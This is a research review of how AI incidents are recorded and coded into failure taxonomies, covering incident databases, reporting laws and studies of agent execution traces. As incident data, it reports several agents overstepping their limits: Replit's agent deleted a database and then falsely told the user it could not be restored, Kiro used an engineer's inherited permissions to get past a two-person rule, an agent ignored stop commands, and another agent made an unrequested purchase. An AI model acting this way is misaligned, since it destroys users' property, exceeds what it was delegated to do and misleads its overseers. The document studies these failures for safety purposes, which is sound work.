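Companies may withhold information they have, such as which version of a model was running and what permissions it had. Other information was never logged, or the logs were destroyed. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reports. They add that a claim of causation depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which may be impossible to establish. Companies also don't notice every incident themselves. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

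For AI agents, Wang and colleagues list several things that neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC records:

- how autonomously the agent was running
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was an approval checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who bore the harm

The last item seems too strong, since the AIID's record of the Kiro outage lists the service's customers among those harmed, but such a list does not show what each party lost.

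To apply the hypothesis about acting without consent, a coder has to know whether a barrier existed outside the agent and what the agent's credentials allowed. Press coverage supplied much of this information for PocketOS and Kiro, but many incidents get far less attention. Wang and colleagues reduced autonomy to two levels, low and high, because reports described approval requirements and background execution too inconsistently for finer distinctions. Autonomy therefore counts as "high" both when a user approves a plan before the agent starts and when a user only reads a summary afterwards, although only the first user could have stopped the agent in advance.

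Omissions in a report are also ambiguous. If an article doesn't mention an approval step, there may have been none, or the journalist may not have asked. A coder who always assumes there was none will end up with "no checkpoint" as one of the most frequent codes in the study, even though some of those systems may have had one.

### Overlap between the databases

Comparing two databases gives some idea of how much each one misses. Wang and colleagues took the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 in the AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, and found that six were in both. The Jaccard overlap is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of items in either:

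J = 6 / (20 + 16 − 6) = 6/30 = 0.20

The formula subtracts 6 because 20 + 16 counts the shared incidents twice. Identical sets would score 1, but sets of 20 and 16 can score at most 16/20, or 0.8. Someone who used only the AIID would have missed 14 of the 30 incidents, and someone who used only the AIAAIC would have missed 10.

This measure is rough because it depends on titles. The AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion uses the phrase "AI coding assistant", so a title search for "agent" would miss it. Wang and colleagues also searched more widely, by product name and tag, and retrieved 979 records with only 29 duplicates across the two databases. Of the 950 distinct incidents, about 3% (29/950) therefore appeared in both. The true overlap may be higher, because titles and descriptions of the same event can differ so much that nobody matches the entries.

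Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals they have not caught. The AIID contained six of the AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all published incidents of this kind, then its 16 are 30% of about 53:

(20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

About 23 incidents would then be in neither database. This estimate assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both include the most prominent news stories, so the true total is probably higher. Even that total would include only published incidents.

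### What coders can conclude from published cases

A coder who wants to know whether Fowler would have stopped the purchase from his desk can look for another article or perhaps write to him. CIRAS staff followed up in a similar way, by telephoning the railway workers who had sent in reports. Getting more information from Amazon would be harder, because its lawyers may prefer to keep private the logs that its engineers can see.

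Theoretical sampling can draw only on published cases. The best test of the hypothesis from the Kiro outage would be a case in which a deletion was blocked, but such a case is unlikely to have been published. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

A category may also reflect what journalists cover more than how AI systems fail. In four of the seven incidents coded earlier, the affected party could easily get attention. Fowler writes for a national newspaper, Lemkin runs a community for entrepreneurs, Yue is a director at Meta, and the BBC is a news organisation. Someone with no audience who lost $31 to a shopping agent would probably just have complained to customer service.

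The agents' confessions are another example. After the Replit, PocketOS and Antigravity deletions, the agent admitted fault and the press quoted it. If journalists are more likely to cover deletions with a confession, a coder could wrongly conclude that destructive agents tend to confess. For example, if agents confessed after 200 of every 1,000 deletions, and journalists covered 10% of the deletions with a confession and 2% of the others, they would publish 20 stories with a confession and 16 without. The coder would find confessions in 56% of the cases (20/36), when the true rate is 20%. Reading more stories would not correct the error, and the category would look saturated.

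Defenders of this research can reply that the categories remain valid for the public record, as long as nobody claims more. Wang and colleagues take this position, and present their counts as a description of reported incidents rather than of how often failures happen in use. The public record is worth studying because legislators and customers react to it. Some findings also hold regardless of how an incident became public. For example, a single well-documented outage is enough to show that inherited permissions can defeat a two-person rule.

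The reply works less well for claims about which features of incidents occur together. As the confessions show, selection can exaggerate such an association or even create one, and a grounded theory consists largely of such associations. To check them, a researcher needs cases that came from a source other than the press.

### What mandatory reports would add

Reporting laws could provide such a route. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items for a report as California's law. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents.

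| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Contents | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short description; whether it involved internal use of the model | The same four items | Product and version; dates of start, end and detection; what went wrong; likely cause; harm to users |
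| Public access | Exempt from the public-records law; yearly anonymised summary | Exempt from the public-records law | Unclear |

The European dates are uncertain. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Reporting under Article 73 was probably postponed too, because it concerns those systems. The report contents in the table come from the European Commission's draft templates. Companies send the reports to national authorities, which may not publish them.

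The two American laws cover only very serious events. A "critical safety incident" generally requires a death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. None of the seven incidents coded earlier would qualify as the press described them, and neither would the Kiro outage. Replit's agent made false statements, but it made them to a user, and far less was at stake.

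Mandatory reports would therefore add a few severe cases and leave out most of the failures discussed so far. The question about internal use is still useful for theoretical sampling, because journalists rarely see what happens when developers use their own unreleased models.

Researchers outside government will see little of this material. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. A total such as "three losses of control" is almost useless to a coder, who needs passages to label and cases to compare. New York's reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

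Officials could do the coding themselves. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which might give officials more cases to compare. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and wants the state to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting but are not yet law.

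### Fixed forms and free text

The American forms rely on a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Free text suits open coding, although a few sentences may not contain much to code. The forms also require the reporter to explain why the incident qualifies under the law. A company lawyer who has to show that an incident involved "loss of control" will probably write the description to fit that term, so a coder who later finds a "loss of control" category may only be repeating the statute's wording.

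On the European templates, reporters describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to a final report. An OECD framework instead lists categories of cause, including overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A fixed list makes reports easier to count, but reporters who choose from it do part of the axial coding before any researcher has read the reports. For the Kiro outage, Amazon would presumably have chosen "human error". Fixed categories also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the example of a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, under which most incidents would now be classed as "other".

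Fields for facts are less of a problem than fields for causes. The OECD framework has fields for the system's autonomy and the groups affected by the incident, and a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes one for whether the harm can be remedied. These would fill several of the gaps Wang and colleagues found. The form's designer still decides which features matter, but a coder can ignore a field about autonomy more easily than a cause the company has already chosen.

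*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also recommends that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that authorities link follow-up reports to the first one. A coder could then distinguish cases where there was no approval step from cases where nobody checked whether there was one. For inductive work, the best form would probably combine these factual fields with an account in the reporter's own words and leave out the menu of causes. However, open questions without guidance can produce uninformative answers. For example, an engineer who has never worked with an approval step may not think to mention that there wasn't one.

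## Failure categories coded by hand from AI incidents

Between 2023 and 2026, five teams coded collections of 150 to 695 AI incidents, mostly by hand, and ended up with six to 23 categories. Some of this variation comes from the incidents, since a study of privacy violations would hardly produce the same categories as a study of software crashes. But most teams also started with something outside the reports, such as an older taxonomy or a set of design guidelines, which shaped the categories they found.

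### Two studies from before the spread of AI agents

Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023. They used computationally intensive grounded theory, in which researchers use software to find patterns in a large body of text and then interpret them. Their six failure modes are artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. They also related the modes to the kinds of task the AI was performing and stated the relationships as four propositions for later research.

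*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies how AI changes privacy, using a privacy taxonomy that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006 as the baseline from before modern AI. Of the 1,049 cases in the AIAAIC at the time, 364 had a privacy label. Two coders read the sources for these cases and removed 54 that involved no AI or no risk to users' privacy. They then read a random 69 of the 685 cases without the label and added the 11 that involved privacy, for a total of 321.

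The team used Solove's categories as their first codebook and revised it as they read. They merged "appropriation", the use of someone's identity for another person's ends, into "distortion", the spreading of false information about someone, because appropriation never appeared without distortion. They also added "phrenology/physiognomy", for systems that claim to infer traits such as sexual orientation from a person's face. Of the 12 risks in the final list, only this one emerged from the reports in the weaker sense, because coders had incidents that no existing category covered. The other 11 are Solove's, with narrower definitions. Keeping his categories is reasonable in a study that measures change against a baseline, but it would be a mistake to cite the list as one that coders found inductively.

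Two coders independently labelled the risks involved in 65 of the cases and reached a kappa above 0.8 for every risk, with an average of 0.94. These scores don't cover the more debatable judgement of whether AI had created the risk, made it worse or left it unchanged, which the coders settled by discussing all 321 incidents together. The study's main result, that AI created or worsened the risk in 298 incidents, depends on those discussions.

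### 695 agent incidents

Wang and colleagues adapted this procedure for AI agents. They checked more than 400 products, kept the 98 that met their definition of an agent, and searched the databases for those names. Two of the researchers then read the sources for all 950 candidates from the wider search described earlier and excluded 255. In 135 cases the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the trouble did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. The two researchers' agreement on 50 candidates that both screened had a kappa of 0.85.

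Their definition of an agent includes Alexa speakers and companion chatbots as well as coding agents. A definition focused on software that carries out long tasks alone would have excluded many of the 695 incidents.

Before reading any incidents, Wang and colleagues chose a framework based on the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction by Saleema Amershi and colleagues. The guidelines are arranged by when a user deals with a system: initially, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. Wang and colleagues merged the first stage into the second, because people may still be unsure what an agent is and can do while it is already working. Within this framework they worked inductively. They wrote a short description of what had broken down in each of 200 randomly selected incidents, assigned each description to one of the three stages, and grouped the descriptions in each stage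 into candidate failure modes. They recoded all 200 incidents after every revision, a process close to constant comparison, and needed more than sixteen rounds before the definitions stopped changing.

The team split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, which is how they separated the two ways of failing to stop an agent described earlier. They merged modes that seemed to describe the same breakdown from different positions. In some incidents, users could not tell what an agent had access to. Snapchat's My AI, for example, told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In others, the agent did more than anyone had asked, as when Operator bought the eggs. The team put both kinds under "boundary violation" because they judged that the agent had gone beyond what users understood they had delegated.

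The merger is defensible, but it groups together failures that need different remedies. An honest statement about location data would have solved the Snapchat user's problem, but no statement would have stopped Operator from paying.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
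| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
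| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several modes, so the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident. The kappa values come from 139 incidents that two researchers coded independently.

Sorting by the borrowed stages separated some similar failures. Wang and colleagues describe "insufficient control", "intervention or handoff failure" and "no effective repair" as one capacity at three moments, because they concern whether a user can limit an action beforehand, stop it while it is happening, and reverse it afterwards. A team that had not sorted its descriptions by stage might have put all three in one category. The Kiro outage, another example, appears under "overextension of delegated authority",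 a mode for permissions that gradually spread, but Kiro seems to have received the engineer's access in one step, when it got the task. "Boundary violation" would fit about as well.

### The same modes at low and high autonomy

On the two-level scale of autonomy described earlier, 453 incidents involved low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 involved high autonomy. All 12 modes occurred at both levels but took different forms. At low autonomy, "no effective repair" includes a false accusation by Microsoft Copilot that came back three days after its removal. At high autonomy, it includes the drive that Google's Antigravity erased. The first required correcting a statement, and the second required recovering files.

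Wang and colleagues call this result a property of their taxonomy rather than a claim about agents. They built the taxonomy from a corpus of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they concede that a corpus weighted towards autonomous agents might have led them to divide the failures differently. If the result did hold generally, a list of failure categories made for chatbots would still work for agents.

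Their descriptions suggest that a team reading mostly about agents would have had good reason to split "no timely intervention" into two modes, especially as only six of its incidents were low-autonomy. Among the high-autonomy cases, they distinguish agents that acted too fast for anyone to react, as at PocketOS, from agents that had no approval step before a consequential action. In one example of the latter, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration.

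Parts of the result also rest on few incidents. "No timely intervention" accounts for 22% of the high-autonomy incidents (54/242) but only about 1% of the low-autonomy ones (6/453), and only five high-autonomy incidents involve dependency. If the coders had read a handful of reports differently, one of the modes might have occurred at only one level. Comparing the levels is also difficult because the corpus runs from 2016 to 2026 and most high-autonomy incidents are recent. Some apparent effects of autonomy may come from newer products or from a change in what journalists find interesting.

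### How much the saturation check can show

Wang and colleagues rechecked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 incidents that belonged in the study. Because all 23 fitted existing modes, Wang and colleagues concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search had not been exhaustive.

The sample gives an estimate of how many incidents the search missed:

2,775 × 23/280 ≈ 228

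Allowing for sampling error, the true number is between about 150 and 330. On the central estimate, the corpus contains three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases (695 out of 923), a respectable share for a search by product name and title.

The claim about modes is weaker. Suppose that a share q of the missed incidents would need a new mode. The chance that a random 23 include none of these is (1 − q)²³. The largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

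(1 − q)²³ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12

Up to 12% of the missed incidents, or about 28, could therefore still need a mode that isn't on the list. To bring the limit down to 1% by this formula, the team would need to examine 299 relevant incidents without finding a new mode. That is more than they probably missed, so in practice they would have to screen all the remaining records.

The check could easily have overlooked a mode as common as one of the 12 already on the list. "Limited visibility", for example, occurs in 38 of the 695 incidents (5.5%). If it were equally common among the missed incidents, a sample of 23 would contain no example of it about 27% of the time (0.945²³).

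Lee and colleagues had made the same kind of claim with less evidence. The 11 privacy incidents in their random sample needed no new category, which puts an upper limit of 24% on the share of privacy incidents that would need one. They also checked 50 AIID incidents that mentioned privacy. Of these, 13 were relevant and missing from the AIAAIC, and all 13 fitted their list. This is some reassurance, although the 13 came from a keyword search in a different database.

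These limits assume that coders can tell when an incident needs a new mode, which depends on how broad the existing modes are. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, face the same problem when they estimate the chance that an AI system's next failure will be unlike any testers have already seen. Their method works with several rules for what counts as new. A failure might be new if it belongs to a category that hasn't occurred before, or if the fixes made so far would not have prevented it. These two rules can disagree about the same incident. The unauthorised export of customer records isn't new by the first rule, because it falls under the same mode as the PocketOS deletion, but it is new by the second, because delaying the permanent deletion of files does not stop an export.

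Their method is related to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Good estimated the chance that the next observation belongs to a new category by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of observations. For Wang and colleagues' list, the estimate is zero because even the rarest mode has 38 incidents. But the team could have got a similar result from almost any collection by merging categories until none was rare.

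Instead of sampling at random, a grounded theorist would use theoretical sampling to look for the cases least likely to fit the categories. Wang and colleagues give one example, an agent that acts for several parties with conflicting interests, so that a person doesn't know whose interests it is serving. They had no such incident, but they expect this case to be the most likely to need a new mode.

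### Generative AI and production failures

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the same two databases, all involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They started from a taxonomy of AI failures that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published in 2022. Its categories concern engineering, but many of the reports described systems that worked as designed and people who used them badly or maliciously, so the team added failure modes for use. The final list has 14 failure modes, grouped by whether the failure arose in design, development, release or use. The largest is "malicious use", with 198 incidents, mostly involving deepfakes. "Hallucination", in which a system presents false information as fact, has 56. The additions are better evidence that categories can be found inductively than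 anything in the privacy study, because a whole group of incidents did not fit the original taxonomy.

The team also coded the harm in each incident, using a much finer list, and 12 kinds of harm occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 12/499, meaning that about one in 40 further incidents would involve a kind of harm not in the corpus. Finer categories take longer to fill, so this doesn't imply that generative AI is more surprising than agents.

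One of the coders' rules fits badly with grounded theory. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case they could imagine. For example, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered for it. The rule makes coding more consistent, but it means the coders imagined some of the harms in the data. This is a greater problem for the harm counts than for the failure modes.

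*Compound AI System Reliability* avoids much of this guesswork because its two researchers accepted only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis. Of their 150 incidents, 97 come from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects, and companies supplied the other 53, anonymised. Each incident had either affected users or alerted the on-call engineer. The researchers recorded where each failure began, how it spread, how it was detected and how long detection took. They grouped their 23 failure modes into five categories by the part of the system where the failure began.

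Reports of this kind include causes that newspapers would leave out. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a different model from the one that processed users' queries. The system kept retrieving documents, most of them irrelevant, and wrote fluent answers based on them. Nobody noticed for nine days, until a user complained. A journalist would probably have reported that a chatbot gave wrong answers, and a coder would have labelled it "hallucination".

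The sample is small for such a detailed list. The eight least frequent modes have only 24 incidents between them, an average of three each, so a few more cases could easily change these categories. The sample also leans towards a few popular software frameworks, and the company incidents come from a small number of organisations.

### Lists and theories

The 14 failure modes for generative AI are only a list by Corbin and Strauss's standard for a theory. Li and colleagues count which failures occur with which harms, and call their analysis strictly correlative because the reports rarely establish a cause. The privacy taxonomy is also a list, but it includes explanations. One is that surveillance has grown partly because developers need large amounts of training data.

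*Compound AI System Reliability* also presents a list, but it seems close to a theory. In 51% of its incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The researchers attribute this to engineers monitoring each component separately when the fault lies in how the components fit together. With this explanation, the pattern has a condition, a process and a consequence, so a grounded theorist would probably have made it the core category. The researchers instead treat it as one of three patterns that cut across their list.

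They also ran an experiment, which coders of press reports cannot do. On a test system with six components, they deliberately caused one fault for each of the 23 modes and measured what happened with and without various safeguards. When each component had its own share of memory and other resources, the proportion of simultaneous requests affected by a fault fell from 78% to 28%. This result supports the safeguard, at least on that system, but it is weaker evidence that 23 is the right number of modes, because the researchers designed the faults to match the list.

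Zhan and colleagues come closest to a theory in form, because they predict, in four propositions, which modes will occur with which kinds of task. The propositions predate the wide use of agents and would need retesting on current systems.

Wang and colleagues' claim that a system's points of human involvement shape its failures is also theoretical, but their method partly assumes it. They defined their failure modes by what people could know, see, stop or undo, and they excluded incidents in which the trouble arose elsewhere, so their coding was bound to find that the interaction matters. The claim may still be true, and they propose a fair way to test it by keeping the model and the task the same, varying the points at which a person is involved, and comparing the failures. For instance, if Operator had only been able to report prices, Fowler would have received a list of eggs and their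 prices.

### Replit in three schemes

The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database at Replit shows how much the schemes differ. Wang and colleagues classified the incident themselves, and the other two classifications in the table follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | Category | Where to look for a remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | In the interface, so that a freeze becomes a limit the agent cannot override |
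| Li and colleagues | Failure to comply with contextual norms; hallucination | In the model's development, so that it meets users' expectations and makes fewer false claims |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | Tool failure, with "permission escalation via tooling" as the nearest mode | In the connection between the agent and the database |

Only the first fits well. The generative AI scheme covers the agent's false statement that nobody could restore the data, but not the deletion, which has to go under a mode that the researchers illustrate with gibberish and parroting. Only three of their 499 incidents involved systems that produced code, so they had little occasion to consider such cases. In the scheme for production failures, "permission escalation" suggests that the agent gained access it wasn't supposed to have, whereas Replit's agent seems to have had the access all along. That study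 might not have included the incident at all, since press reports are not a root-cause analysis.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the choice in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, by using separate fields for who acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Under their definitions, Replit is a case in which the agent acted, no adversary was involved and the harm was real. Analysts can combine the fields to suit their question. But even the simplest field required judgement, and the curators marked who acted as debatable in 113 of the 487 records.

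### Applying a codebook and deriving it again

The high kappa values in these studies show that people with the same codebook applied it consistently. They don't show that another team would have derived the same codebook. The two researchers who coded Wang and colleagues' 139 test incidents had written the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds. In the privacy study, the second coder trained on 132 cases before the test. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, the coders had already gone through two rounds of reconciliation. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

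Wang and colleagues' lowest agreement score, 0.74 for behavioural drift, may be low only because drift is rare. If drift was as common in the test set as in the whole corpus, each coder applied the label to about 11 of the 139 incidents, and roughly five disagreements would be enough to produce that score.

Two teams can each code consistently and still disagree with each other. For example, one team might group four of the incidents coded earlier (PocketOS, Antigravity, OpenClaw and the darts notification) by why nobody stopped the system. It would put PocketOS, Antigravity and the notification together because there was no time to intervene, and OpenClaw in its own category because the agent ignored commands to stop. Another team might group the same incidents by main harm, with PocketOS, Antigravity and OpenClaw under lost data and the notification under false information. Both rules are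 easy to apply, so coders within each team could well reach a kappa of 1.

The two teams have no labels in common, so kappa cannot compare them. It is possible to compare which incidents they put together. Four incidents make six pairs, and each team puts three of the pairs together. If the teams had grouped at random, they would have had 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 of these pairs in common on average. They actually share one, PocketOS and Antigravity, out of a possible three. A correction for chance like the one in kappa gives

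(1 − 1.5) / (3 − 1.5) ≈ −0.33

which is worse than random grouping. Statisticians call this measure the adjusted Rand index. Four incidents prove nothing about real studies, but the same calculation works for 695.

None of the five teams had a second group derive categories from the same reports without seeing the first group's list. The closest substitute is a rough comparison between separate studies. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET at Georgetown University, is based on reports in the AI Incident Database and, like the study by Zhan and colleagues, has six categories. Three of them, AI failures, AI misuse and failures of human oversight, look much like Zhan and colleagues' artifact malfunction, artifact misuse and agency oversight. CSET's other three are harm by design, attacks on AI systems and integration harm, which do not match Zhan and colleagues' bias, unresponsiveness and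 value misalignment. CSET also divides its categories by whether the harm was intentional, and an analyst who starts with that division will naturally have separate categories for misuse and attacks.

This partial agreement is mildly encouraging. Technical failure, misuse and inadequate supervision may be hard to miss in any large collection of AI incidents. But most people could have named these categories before reading any reports, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they came from the data.

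Agreement among the other studies would be even harder to interpret, because it might result from their shared background. Wang and colleagues took their procedure from the privacy study, and Li and colleagues took their list of privacy harms from it. All three studies have researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and Hong Shen co-wrote two of them.

For the independent comparison suggested earlier, a second team would need to code the reports without seeing the codebook, the stages or the names of the modes. Language models can make many such attempts with little human effort, although their training data probably includes the existing taxonomies. People could start with the generative AI study, since Li and colleagues have published their dataset. A team that had never seen the labels could code the same 499 incidents from the original news stories.

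## Failure categories from agent execution traces, tested on other systems

Unlike teams that code press reports, researchers who run agents themselves can see what an agent did at each step, because the software keeps an execution trace, the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during a task. They can check what led up to a puzzling step, run more tasks if they have too few traces, and repeat a task after changing one part of the system. Perrow complained that accident investigators examine only systems that failed, but these researchers can also keep the traces of successful runs and compare them with the failures.

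Reading traces is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotating 170 failed runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

Traces also leave out much of what matters in an incident. Most traces in these studies come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, such as writing a chess program or answering exam questions. Nobody depends on the results, so there are no customers, no lost data and no company deciding how much access to grant. A failure usually means that the agent did not complete the task. If the agent completed the task but deleted something along the way, the run could count as a success unless the benchmark checked for the damage. A researcher doing axial coding on these traces would have almost nothing to record about how people responded or what the consequences were for them.

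Not everyone can get complete traces. The study that produced MAST, the codebook described next, would have included Manus, a commercial agent, but its full traces could not be obtained. Outsiders would probably have the same difficulty getting traces for most of the products in the incident databases.

### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a codebook that several later studies use for comparison. MAST covers systems in which several agents divide a task among themselves. In one of these, ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company.

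The researchers collected 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five such systems working on programming and mathematics. Six expert annotators each spent over 20 hours on open coding, constant comparison and memos, stopping when they judged they had reached theoretical saturation. The team calls its choice of systems theoretical sampling, but it seems to have picked all five for their variety rather than letting the emerging categories guide the choice.

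Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they had reached an average kappa of 0.88 and a list of 14 failure modes.

| Category | Failure modes and their share of all failures found |
| --- | --- |
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
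| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the result | Incorrect verification (9.1%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares for each failure category come from 1,642 traces, which a language model labelled using the finished codebook. Most of the traces are from systems built on GPT-4o and other models of that period, so current systems may have a different mix of failures.

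Some of the failure modes look the same but have different causes. An agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, because it ignored a message, or because it lost part of the conversation. In one trace, an agent managing a phone service did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, and the supervisor did not ask, so repeated logins failed. Cemri and colleagues separated these causes because they need different fixes, which was also the reason for splitting "could not stop it" into two codes earlier.

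The researchers tested some repairs directly. ChatDev's agents sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving that agent the last word raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, with the same underlying model. Adding a check that the program met the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These experiments are better evidence that the failure modes matter than any measure of agreement between annotators.

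### Agreement on unseen systems

The MAST team next tried its codebook on two systems it had not used during development, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and on two new benchmarks. Human annotators using the unchanged definitions reached a kappa of 0.79. This is good evidence that the codes apply elsewhere, because people could recognise "repeating steps" or "stopping too early" in an unfamiliar system and mostly agreed about where these occurred.

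The test was probably small. The published human annotations cover 21 traces, and the three earlier rounds account for 15 of them, which would leave about six for the new systems.

A larger test of the same kind would still not show that the 14 modes cover every failure. For example, MAST has no code for a run that fails because an outside service is down. Two annotators who both notice this cause will leave all 14 codes blank, which counts as agreement when kappa is calculated. Kappa can therefore be high on a system whose most common failure is missing from the codebook. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

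Other researchers have looked for failures that MAST doesn't cover, with very different results. AgentRx, a program that Barke and colleagues built to diagnose failed runs, sorts them into nine categories, four of which have no counterpart in MAST. These four include requests that no available tool can carry out and runs that a safety filter blocks. When the team ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, it gave 7.6% of them a label that MAST lacks. That figure is approximate, because AgentRx chose the right category between 46% and 66% of the time on traces with human labels.

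In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults, and sorted them into 65 types. According to their mapping between the two lists, 63% of the failures belonged to types without a MAST counterpart. They also inspected 50 of the failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas the mapping implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50. By the formula given earlier, kappa is only about 0.32, because both methods classed most of the failures as not expressible and would often have agreed by chance. Careful people can disagree about whether a codebook covers a failure.

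The results differ mainly because they come from different material. MAST's own traces come from teams of agents on benchmarks, while the GitHub failures include single agents, changed interfaces and broken servers, which MAST was never meant to describe. Li, Bahsoon and Chen found a similar contrast within their own data, where failures from research papers mostly concerned planning, reasoning and knowledge, and those from GitHub mostly concerned tools and infrastructure. They caution that this may reflect what each source tends to report. A codebook that seems complete when compared with research papers could therefore miss much of what programmers spend their time fixing.

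### Nine categories on held-out traces

Barke and colleagues tested transfer differently, by applying their nine categories, with the definitions unchanged, to 45 further traces from nine kinds of task. Three annotators had developed the categories from agent runs in three settings: a simulated shop, diagnosing faults in cloud services, and open-ended work with websites and files. For each run, they looked for the critical failure, meaning the first one from which the agent never recovered.

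Every held-out trace received a label, but the annotators had to choose exactly one of the nine categories for each critical failure. They would have put a failure that fitted none of them into the nearest one. A "none of these" option would have made the test more informative. Ten of the 45 traces also came from the same collection as the web and file traces, so they were not entirely new.

The frequencies of the failure categories differed between settings. In the shop, a third of the critical failures occurred because the user had not provided enough information, but none did in the web and file tasks or in the held-out traces. Safety filters and access restrictions accounted for 20.5% of the critical failures in the web and file tasks, 2.2% in the held-out traces and none in the other two settings. "Misinterpretation of tool output" was more stable, accounting for between 20.5% and 34.1%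 in every setting. An engineer could reasonably use the same list of categories for a new agent, but not the same order of priorities.

### Predicting failures from a design

The frequencies of MAST's failure modes also vary by system. OpenManus tends to repeat steps, while AppWorld often stops too early. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

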